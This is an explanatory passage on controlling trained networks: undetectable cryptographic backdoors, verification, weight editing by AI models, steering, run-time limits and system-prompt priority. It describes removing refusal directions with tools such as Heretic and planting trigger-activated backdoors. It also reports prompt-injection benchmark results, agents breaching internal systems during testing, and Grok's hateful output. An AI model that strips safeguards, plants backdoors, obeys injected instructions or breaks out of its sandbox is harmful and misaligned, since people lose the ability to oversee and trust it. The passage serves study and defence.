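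The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. Each neuron in the first layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is a random offset, and g · x means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The contractor picks a secret list s and chooses each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts the angle by half a turn, and since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every neuron's output changes sign. The network's final score is a weighted sum of these outputs, so it changes sign as well, and a rejection becomes an approval.

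To discover this, the bank would have to notice that the lists g are not quite random. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can do so without knowing s. Nobody has proved this assumption, called the hardness of continuous learning with errors. But such an algorithm would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

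The theorem doesn't cover the language models that companies train. Goldwasser's team proved a similar result for one other simple kind of network, under a different assumption, but nobody has proved one for a transformer after ordinary training. The theorem also assumes a dishonest trainer who picks the random numbers, so a developer who trains a network from scratch and draws those numbers honestly has no reason to expect such a backdoor. A developer who builds on downloaded weights can't rule one out by inspecting them.

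A developer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, one that only multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. Then for any list r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If the network is meant to compute a linear function, the developer can find the answer for a suspicious input x without giving the network x itself. The developer picks a random r, asks for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts the second from the first. Each input looks random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) and extended it to some more complicated functions. No one knows of a similar identity for tasks such as replying correctly to a customer's email.

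### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification can sometimes give a developer certainty about a trained network without explaining how it works. Gross's model checking, which earlier proved properties of a taxi policy, needed a list of every possible state, but verification tools for networks can handle continuous inputs. The developer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the tool tries either to prove that the condition holds throughout the region or to find an input that violates it.

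Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁),

and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The tool can start by working out a range for each step. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both neurons lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but not good enough. The tool then splits the problem. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second neuron is zero, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron is zero and y is again at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the proof is complete.

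Every neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network. In practice, tools avoid most of the splitting into cases by calculating tighter ranges.

Katz's team used their tool on networks of 300 neurons that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. They proved, among other properties, that within certain ranges of distance and speed, a network never classifies the situation as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later tools can handle image networks with millions of weights, and the yearly competition for such tools has included a network with 138 million. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many. Proofs for the large image networks also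 cover only small sets of inputs, typically the images that differ very slightly from one photo.

The regions are small partly because larger ones are harder to verify, and partly because nobody can specify the regions that matter. A developer can prove that the network will still recognise the stop sign in a particular photo after any tiny change to the pixels. To prove that it recognises every stop sign, she would first have to define the set of all images that show one, and she could then use that definition instead of the network.

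The collision networks don't have this difficulty because they have only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. An engineer can describe a dangerous approach by giving a range for each input, but no range of token values picks out the conversations in which an assistant should admit a mistake.

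## What editing the weights changes

A developer who finds a fault in a trained network can edit its weights directly instead of fine-tuning it, usually by adding a simple update to the old values. Such an edit takes little computation and may change less than a thousandth of the network. Making an edit that works on the intended inputs is often easy, but predicting its effect on other inputs is much harder.

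### Replacing a fact

Suppose a language model completes "The company's head office is in" with "Leeds", but the company has moved to York. In 2022 Meng and colleagues published a method for correcting such facts, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single table of weights W in one layer. When the model reads the company's name, the neurons that feed into this table have certain activations k, and the table turns them into the output Wk. ROME searches for a different output v that would lead the model to answer "York", then replaces W with

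W′ = W + (v − Wk) qᵀ / (q · k).

Here q is a list of numbers computed from k and from the activations that ordinary text produces. The number added in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v − Wk times the j-th entry of q, divided by q · k. A table built this way from two lists has rank one, hence the name. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the layer produces the desired output whenever its input is k.

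For any other activations k′, the output changes by

(v − Wk) · (q · k′)/(q · k).

If the fraction is 0, nothing changes, and if it is 0.9, the layer makes 90% of the correction. The developer wants it close to 1 for every phrase that refers to the company and close to 0 for everything else. ROME's choice of q keeps the fraction small on ordinary text only on average.

The formula does not account for what the new fact implies. To name the river that runs through the city where the company is based, the model has to use the new fact in a second step, which may depend on other layers and activations. Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested this in 2023 with *MQuAKE*, a set of multi-step questions. Models edited with the methods of the time could recall the new facts but failed badly on these questions.

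Meng's team chose where to edit by disturbing a model's activity until it lost a fact, then restoring the activity piece by piece to see which part brought the answer back. Hase and colleagues later found that this test did not identify the layer where an edit would work best (cited in Ji, 2026, *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*). A developer can therefore change a fact without having found where the model stores it, so a successful edit is poor evidence that she has found the right place.

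*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested whether leading language models could make a small Qwen model do a simple task, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb, by editing its weights without gradient descent. The editing models received the weights and 16 examples of the task, but the small model had no examples in its prompt. It scored 0–3% before editing and 88.5% after Claude Fable 5.1's completed edits, about the same as when it was fine-tuned on the 16 examples or had them in its prompt.

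Many of the edits used a few neurons that detected the prompt's format and then pushed the model's activity in the same direction as examples would have. When the researchers rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13% with Fable's edits but was still 89% with examples in the prompt. In another condition, the editors knew that their edits would be scored on four particular wordings. Average accuracy over the four rose from 32% to 78%, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%, and the typical edit grew to 8.7 million weights.

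Fable's edits did not change the small model's general ability to predict text. Gemini 4's edits lowered the model's accuracy on the other tasks by 13 points on average. Two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights, so even a small edit can have wide effects. In a variant without labelled examples, Gemini wrote circuits for two arithmetic tasks that got every unseen number right, but one of the circuits left the model almost unable to predict ordinary text. For capitals, antonyms and translations, Gemini stored the answers one by one, and the model's accuracy on other words was at most 17%.

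### Steering vectors and differences between models

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a program adds to a model's activations at some layer to shift the model's behaviour. A developer can obtain one by running the model on two sets of texts, such as flattering and frank replies, and subtracting the average activations for one set from those for the other.

Adding a steering vector has the same effect as changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. If the layer computes Wh + b from the activations h, then adding s times the vector gives

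(Wh + b) + s·u = Wh + (b + s·u).

A developer who replaces a layer's bias b with b + s·u gets the same output for every input without running an extra program. If the layer has no bias, as in many language models, she can add one. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) derive a broader equivalence between changes to activity and changes to weights, which holds approximately when the changes are small.

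A developer can also subtract the weights of one model from those of another. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, the researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show a trait and a second copy on answers that show the opposite. If the two copies end up with weights w₊ and w₋, the developer can shift a model from the same family by

w ← w + s(w₊ − w₋).

Editing the weights can change how neurons respond to one another, whereas a new bias only adds the same amount every time. If the edit uses two copies of a model, both must come from the same starting model, because neurons in the same position in unrelated networks can have entirely different functions.

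### A model that kept repeating itself

The most widely discussed edit comes from the same MIT experiments as the Breakout network. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that can reason in writing before it answers, but when it does, it tends to repeat the same few lines. Takehi and colleagues gave it up to 32,768 tokens per answer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It ran out of tokens on 93% of its attempts and scored 7.9%.

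The team asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's maths without training the model. Honnibal points out that Astra worked quite differently on this task than on Breakout, because it could run Python and test the model on 50 batches of practice problems.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text made progress and the other looped. Astra recorded the model's activity on each text, took the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text, and scaled it to length 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the model's activity moves when the model loops.

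In each layer, neuron j has an activation hⱼ, and the layer adds hⱼ times a list of weights wⱼ to the model's activity. Astra changed these lists by

wⱼ ← wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u.

If u is (1, 0) and wⱼ is (3, 4), then α = 1 changes wⱼ to (0, 4), and the neuron no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, wⱼ becomes (−15, 4), and the neuron pushes strongly the other way. On practice problems, using α = 1 for every neuron in two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%. Using a random direction instead raised it only to 12.5%. Astra's final edit used α = 6 for the 64 neurons in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping. Each neuron has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

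After the edit, the model scored 48.1% on MATH-500 and ran out of tokens on 33% of its answers. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

All the changes in a layer are multiples of u, so together they add (v · h)u to the model's activity, where v holds one number per neuron. This is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) makes the same point and credits Astra with a clever choice of data, because the short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own answers did.

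Astra found u in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing v by trial and error. Barry treated this second step as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

minimise Σ|vⱼ|, with v · h ≤ −δ on looping text and |v · h| ≤ ε on productive text.

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push elsewhere. Keeping Σ|vⱼ| small makes most entries of v zero, which also determines the neurons to edit. A solver took about a minute for each run, and the edit worked as well as Astra's while changing an eighth as many weights. Barry also reports that a plain steering vector has the same effect.

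In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5, which fixed the problem in a different place. Claude made the word "Wait" less likely, because the model tended to write it before repeating itself, and made the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It also shrank all the model's final scores, multiplying them by 0.6 in two of the three runs. The probabilities depend on each score divided by the temperature, so multiplying the scores by 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature from the 0.6 Kundu used to 1, except that it also strengthens a penalty on words the model has already used. Shrinking the scores alone accounts for about a third of the gain in maths and nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

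A developer can also avoid most of the loops without editing the weights. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a test of the original model with its reasoning mode off, as Qwen ships it.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning mode on | 0 | 7.9% |
| Astra's edit | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Barry's linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
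| Barry's linear program, Barry's own direction | 16,271 | 47.8% |
| Claude's edit after 50 batches | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Only the shrunken scores from that edit | 1,024 | 20.9% |
| Original, reasoning mode off | 0 | 44.0–51.7% |

With the reasoning mode off, Astra's edit slightly lowered the model's scores, by 2.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.7 on IFEval. Takehi's team replies that turning the mode off doesn't fix the weights. That is true, but a developer who only wanted better answers from this model could have turned the mode off instead of editing the weights.

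More testing did not always improve the results. With 10 and 25 batches of practice problems, Astra's edits scored 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500, while Claude reached 51.4% with 10 batches. Astra's IFEval score was lower after 25 batches than after 10. Both studies made only one edit per testing budget, so chance may explain some of these differences.

### Obstacles and missing abilities

Every answer that the original Qwen model finished in Kundu's test was correct. It scored low because it seldom finished, so an edit that got it to finish could raise its score without improving its maths. By comparison, Gemma 3 270M is a small Google model that rarely loops. Astra's best edit moved its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to 7.7%, and Claude's moved it from 9.2% to 8.3%. Takehi's team concludes that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability but couldn't add an ability the model lacked.

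Later experiments mostly support this. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the same Qwen model, which can also read images, for six new tasks. One task was transcribing English handwriting, and the reference transcripts had a space before every comma and full stop. Claude's edit made the model add these spaces, which cut the word error rate by about 40%, although the model read the handwriting hardly any better. On Arabic handwriting, which the model reads poorly, one edit cut character errors by 20% by making the output more consistent. Another edit, made with more test runs, increased them by 10%.

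The maths results were worse. The researchers allowed 256 tokens per answer, and two thirds of the model's replies hit that limit, so Claude built a steering direction for concise writing. This raised accuracy on practice problems by 4 points, but on harder problems accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1% because the edited model had cut reasoning it needed. In an early version, the concise texts used to build the direction skipped the reasoning altogether. The edited model did the same, and its practice score nearly halved.

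A model can also edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen models of four sizes examine their weights and test changes. In its best session, the largest model, with 27 billion weights, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Part of this gain probably came from fewer answers running out of tokens. In five of the first eight sessions with a final check before submission, the model withdrew its edit. The model with 9 billion weights ran 18 tests but still submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

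Fan's team also damaged a copy of the large model by filling eight rows of one weight table with noise, and the copy then solved almost nothing. The undamaged model found the damaged table and wrote new values without seeing the old ones. The repaired copy recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks not used in the repair. Here the ability was still present in the billions of weights that the noise hadn't touched.

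### Repairs to controllers and their side effects

Takehi's team also had Astra repair a network that drove a simulated car. The car had to back up before it could jump a ramp, but the trained policy never backed up and, according to Maier, failed all 256 attempts. Astra received the weights and a recording of one failure, and returned new values for 3.5% of the weights. The edited policy succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu explains that the edit adds a separate path through a few neurons, which switches off once the car is over the ramp so that the trained network drives from then on. When Hennara's team repeated the repair with Claude, Claude needed to change only 387 weights, compared with about 6,000 for Astra.

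Kundu also tested five of Claude's edits on each of two other failing controllers. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag, but the faulty policy only pushed right. With each of the five edits, the car reached the flag in at least 99.9% of runs. In LunarLander, a spacecraft has to land between two flags, but the faulty policy just hovered. The best edit landed it there 85.6% of the time, short of the 90% success threshold Kundu had set in advance. A well-known hand-written controller for this game landed it 80.3% of the time from the same starting positions.

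The LunarLander edits also came from that controller, which Claude rebuilt from memory inside the network each time. In nine of the ten edits across the two games, Claude disconnected the trained neurons and put a textbook rule in their place. Losing the old policy does little harm when it only hovers, but a language model has many other abilities that a developer wants to keep.

*WeightBench* takes such losses into account. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, score each edit by

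S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c),

where G is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, D the drop on unrelated tests, u the size of the edit and c the share of the computing budget used. A complete repair that costs 10% on unrelated tests scores at most 0.8.

On 13 repair tasks, DeepSeek v4-flash scored an average of 0.19 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.57, but on only nine of the tasks, because it wasn't given the four about reasoning loops. Marasini and colleagues conclude that the models largely failed to repair behaviour without damaging other abilities. The averages don't isolate the effect of that damage, because failed repairs also lowered them, as did runs that scored zero while awaiting review for possible cheating. On separate tasks that tested whether models could recognise repairs requiring knowledge the network never had,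 the three Claude models did no better than guessing.

### Traits, refusals and unlearning

Researchers also use directions to change how a model tends to behave. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Subtracting one while the model answers weakens the trait, but subtracting too much of it also lowers the model's general test scores. The researchers saw fewer side effects when they added the vector during fine-tuning on bad examples and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training did not need to change the weights as much to produce it.

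Refusal is unusually easy to remove. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of 13 open chat models that largely determined whether the model refused a harmful request. The tool Heretic now automates the removal. An engineer quoted by Novaknown considers Astra's repair of Qwen essentially the same method. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't count on its refusals, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

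Hennara and colleagues note that steering directions often pick up accidental features of the texts used to find them, and that prompting or fine-tuning often works better than steering. Skianis and Likas mention a 2026 method that lets an attacker create a backdoor by writing a steering direction into the weights so that it acts only after a trigger.

Unlearning methods also change a trained model's weights, but as the data-filtering experiments showed, they mostly suppress knowledge that a little fine-tuning can bring back. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs a·b, the right answer is 2, and the loss is ½(ab − 2)². The network has learned a = 2 and b = 1, which gives the right answer. An unlearning method could set b to 0, so that the output is 0. The slope of the loss for b is then (0 − 2)·2 = −4, and one training step of size 0.1 raises b to 0.4 and the output to 0.8.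 If the method had also reduced a to 0.1, the same step would raise the output only to 0.002. The output recovers more after the first edit because that edit leaves what the network learned in a intact, while the second removes most of it.

### An edit to ethical priorities

Ji tests whether an edit can change how a model weighs keeping a promise against helping more people. In a typical case, a community group has promised to run a workshop for four people but could instead run a different one for seven. The experiments use small networks built for the purpose.

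In an early test, Ji trained one copy of a network to keep promises and another to help the larger group, then moved the first copy's weights part of the way towards the second's. When keeping a promise conflicted with helping the larger group, the network chose the larger group 60% of the time at the halfway point and 97.5% of the time at three quarters of the way. After a random change as large as the three-quarter move, it chose the larger group 2% of the time. At the halfway point, the network still answered every factual question about the options correctly.

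In a second test, an edit seemed to change the network's priorities but only changed which question it answered. The network had separate weights for the questions "Which option should the group choose?" and "Which option helps more people?". Ji's edit copied the weights for the second question over those for the first. The network then chose the larger group in every conflict, and its factual answers were all still correct. If the aim was to break a promise only for a large benefit, the edit failed, because the network now chose to break promises to help a single extra person.

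The main experiment aimed at this conditional rule. The network takes the two descriptions as input and gives each option a score of n + w, where n is the number of people it helps and w depends on the commitment. Training set w to about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. Ji changed these to 2.5 and 4.5. An ordinary promise to three people then scores 5.5, so the network keeps it when the alternative helps five people and breaks it when the alternative helps six.

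Across six trained copies, the edited network switched to the larger group in all the cases where an ordinary promise should give way and in 83.3% of those with a formal pledge. The remaining failures occurred because some copies confused a room number with the number of people. The edit did not change factual accuracy or decisions about smaller benefits. As a side effect, a pledge to three people and a promise to five now both score 7.5, and the program breaks ties by picking whichever option comes first.

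Ji could choose 2.5 and 4.5 because the network has one number for each kind of commitment and Ji knew where to find it. Ji proposes, but has not run, a blinded study in which an editor would have to find a suitable change without that knowledge. It is still unknown whether anyone could make such an edit in an ordinary language model, which has no separate weight for a formal pledge.

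## What run-time settings fix

The code that turns a language model's scores into text is ordinary software, so a developer can change it without training the model or editing its weights. Some run-time settings therefore provide guarantees about the output, while others, such as the system prompt, only add text to the network's input.

### From scores to text

Suppose a company's program asks a language model whether a customer has paid an invoice. To keep the numbers small, imagine that the model can start its reply with only three tokens: "Sure" (the opening of a friendly sentence), "Yes" or "No". It gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The program turns each score zᵢ into a probability with the softmax formula, which now includes a temperature T:

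pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, "Sure" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.731 |
| No | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.269 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. If the model scores "Yes" one point higher than "No", "Yes" is 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. The formula divides scores by the temperature, which is impossible at temperature 0, so the program picks the highest-scoring token instead. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so if a wrong answer ranks highest, a lower temperature makes the model give that answer more often.

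In the last column, the developer has forbidden "Sure" because the company's software can only handle a yes or a no. The program sets the probability of "Sure" to zero and divides the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" by their sum, 0.335. The reply is then always "Yes" or "No", but if the customer hasn't paid, it is wrong 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 it would be wrong 88% of the time, and at temperature 0 it would always be wrong.

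### Forcing a format

Constrained decoding applies such a ban at every token. The developer supplies a grammar, for example the rules of JSON, a text format with named fields that other software can read. Before each token, the program works out which tokens could come next under the grammar and forbids the rest. The output then follows the grammar whatever the weights are, unless a length limit cuts it off early. The grammar works like a list of actions built into the network, except that the developer can change the grammar for every request.

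*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a ban can't make the right answer less likely, as long as the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. In the invoice example, the chance of a correct "No" rises from 0.090 to 0.269.

The ban can still favour the wrong answer, because the program checks only the next token. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A fit the grammar, but all of its continuations after B do. If the program let the model write freely and discarded every invalid text, 92% of the remaining texts would start with B. With constrained decoding, 90% start with A, and the program then forces the model to produce a continuation it would almost never have written otherwise.

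Researchers disagree about how much enforcing an output format lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on maths, science and logic puzzles. Just asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) blames the enforcement instead. Nguyen's team agree with Lee's. Nguyen's team tested eleven open models and found that constrained output did as well as free output or better when the prompt and format were the same. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers, such as a word of the wrong length.

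Individual models can differ widely from these averages. Three recent closed models in Lee's study lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, but enforcing XML, another structured format, on one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, cut its maths accuracy by 59.4 points. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that enforcement raised a weak model's score from 0% to 75% but lowered the score of a model with 405 billion weights from 92.5% to 35.0%.

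Nguyen's theorem doesn't rule out such losses, because it takes the reasoning before the answer as given. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) suggests that a rigid format keeps small models from writing down intermediate steps. A developer can avoid much of the problem by letting the model reason freely and enforcing the format only on the final answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy in Lee's experiments.

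A valid answer can be false even without any loss of quality. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts into JSON with specified fields. GPT-5.4's output had the required form 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were right, and only 46.9% of its responses had every value right. The marking was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", but some of the errors would matter to a user. For example, one response listed a person as an "American country music artist" when the source text didn't support "American".

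### Repeatable output

The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature 0, where the program makes no random draws, because computers round their sums and the result can depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem.

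In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order of the additions varies mainly because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The last digits of one user's scores therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had thought the cause was the parallel parts of a chip finishing at random times, but a chip that repeats the same multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time. The change in the last digits usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

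Researchers at an AI company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The researchers then rewrote the server's arithmetic so that it added numbers in the same order for every batch size, after which all 1,000 responses were identical.

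This made the server slower. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds without the method, 55 with its first version and 42 with a later one. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown at about 34% for SGLang's version, compared with about 62% for the original. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reported that a single request for repeatable output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this may be why people mostly used repeatable modes for debugging and verification.

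*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technique has since spread to vLLM, SGLang's main rival, and to the training of DeepSeek-V4. These repeatable modes don't work for every model. Qin's team tested two settings of the mode in both vLLM and SGLang. On a Llama model, three of the four gave identical scores in every comparison. On a small Gemma model, each of the four sometimes gave different scores, for example when the server processed a long prompt in pieces. The team's own program, also called Vosti, comes with computer-checked proofs that such choices can't affect the scores, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is still slower than the ordinary modes. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the extra time per token to between 4% and 17%.

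Repeatability matters for more than debugging. In a test by Xin's team, changing only the load on an ordinary SGLang server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. A lack of repeatability can also disrupt reinforcement learning, because the policy gradient formula assumes that the program updating the weights computes the same probabilities as the one that produced the text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when these probabilities differed and nothing corrected for the difference, but training stayed stable when they matched exactly.

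A developer who wants repeatable output at higher temperatures also has to fix the seed, the number that determines the random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed doesn't remove differences caused by rounding. Switching software can matter more than the seed or rounding. Verma cites a survey in which one model's maths accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs that ran the same weights. The success rate of attempts to get around a model's safety training varied by 8.9 points.

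None of this makes a model predictable on a new prompt. With a repeatable server, a developer who has seen the Feynman text once knows that the same prompt will produce it again. If a user adds a comma to the prompt, the developer has to run the model to find out what changes. Repeatable output can also be wrong every time, as the invoice answer was at temperature 0.

### Limits on length, effort and actions

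The loop that produces text can count tokens and stop at a set maximum, whatever the model's weights. In Verma's tests, the model Qwen3-8B solved 0.08% of a set of school maths problems with a limit of 8 tokens per answer, 51.55% with 256 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. The weights and prompts were the same throughout, but with the lower limits most answers stopped before they reached a result. In another run with a limit of 256 tokens, the model reasoned before answering and used all 256 on its reasoning.

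Like Kimi K3, many models have a setting for reasoning effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning for simple tasks at low effort and may skip it for simple queries at medium. The setting changes how much the model tends to write, but the model still determines how much it writes for a particular question. A developer who needs a firm maximum can also set a token limit.

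Ordinary software can also limit what an AI agent does. If the program that carries out an agent's commands blocks every delete command, the agent can't delete files through that program, regardless of how it was trained or what a user persuades it to try. The developer can also restrict an action to certain targets, such as by allowing emails only to addresses on a list.

A rule in the prompt is much weaker than one enforced in code. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) told 32 model configurations in the system prompt not to use any tools, then had a user try to get them to use one. On average, the configurations obeyed the ban 53.2% of the time. A program that carries out no tool commands would enforce the ban every time.

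Such guarantees depend on the software being correct and the permissions being narrow. If an agent may run any code, a ban on the delete command achieves little, because the code can delete files too. A capable agent may also find a flaw in the software, as OpenAI's agents did when they breached internal systems during testing. Checking where an email is going also doesn't establish whether its contents are honest.

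Developers can enforce run-time limits only on copies of the model they run themselves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them with a program that has none of these limits.

### System prompts

A person writes the system prompt in plain language and can change it in seconds. The network processes it as input, using the same weights as for the conversation, and markers separate the two. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, and to give both priority over text that a tool returns, such as a web page. They then have to measure how well a model has learned this order.

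McCauley's team ran 2,323 tests with conflicting instructions. In some, the system prompt forbade a word and the user tried to get the model to write it. In others, the user asked for a summary of some emails, one of which contained instructions. The table shows how often models followed the instruction that should have priority.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
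| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

In similar tests without a conflict, the averages were 96.6% and 98.3%, so most of the failures came from the conflict. The models did not follow instructions in a tool's output 94.0% of the time when the instructions were to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of the time when they were to reply in a different language. The benchmark came out in July 2026, before the current leading models, and Claude's 100% applies only to the situations tested.

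Some models don't prioritise the system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares eight models on conflicts between the system prompt and the user over things like formatting and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some the user, and some neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, although its internal activity showed which side would win. Adding a steering vector raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

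Firmer wording helps on average. When McCauley's team added sentences telling the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, obedience rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. When they also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%. Part of this fall may only reflect a harder test, since a model now had to both keep the rule and give the right refusal. But the change varied widely between models, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1% and Qwen 3 235B rising from 70.6% to 82.0%. A developer can't work out such effects by reading the prompt. This is also true of OpenAI's instruction against goblins, which likewise works only as far as the model has learned to obey.

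The wording of a prompt can also have far larger effects than developers intend. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that a code update at about 11 pm on 7 July added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy, these included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post". Following the second instruction would make a reply to a hateful post hateful too.

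PolitiFact adds that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so more than one change may have contributed. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, but the output depended on both. The network produced antisemitic remarks that weren't in the instructions, and a network with other weights might have responded to the same instructions with blunt but decent replies.

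The July incident was the third such episode that year. xAI said that in February an employee had changed the prompt without approval so that Grok ignored sources saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. After the July incident, xAI removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.
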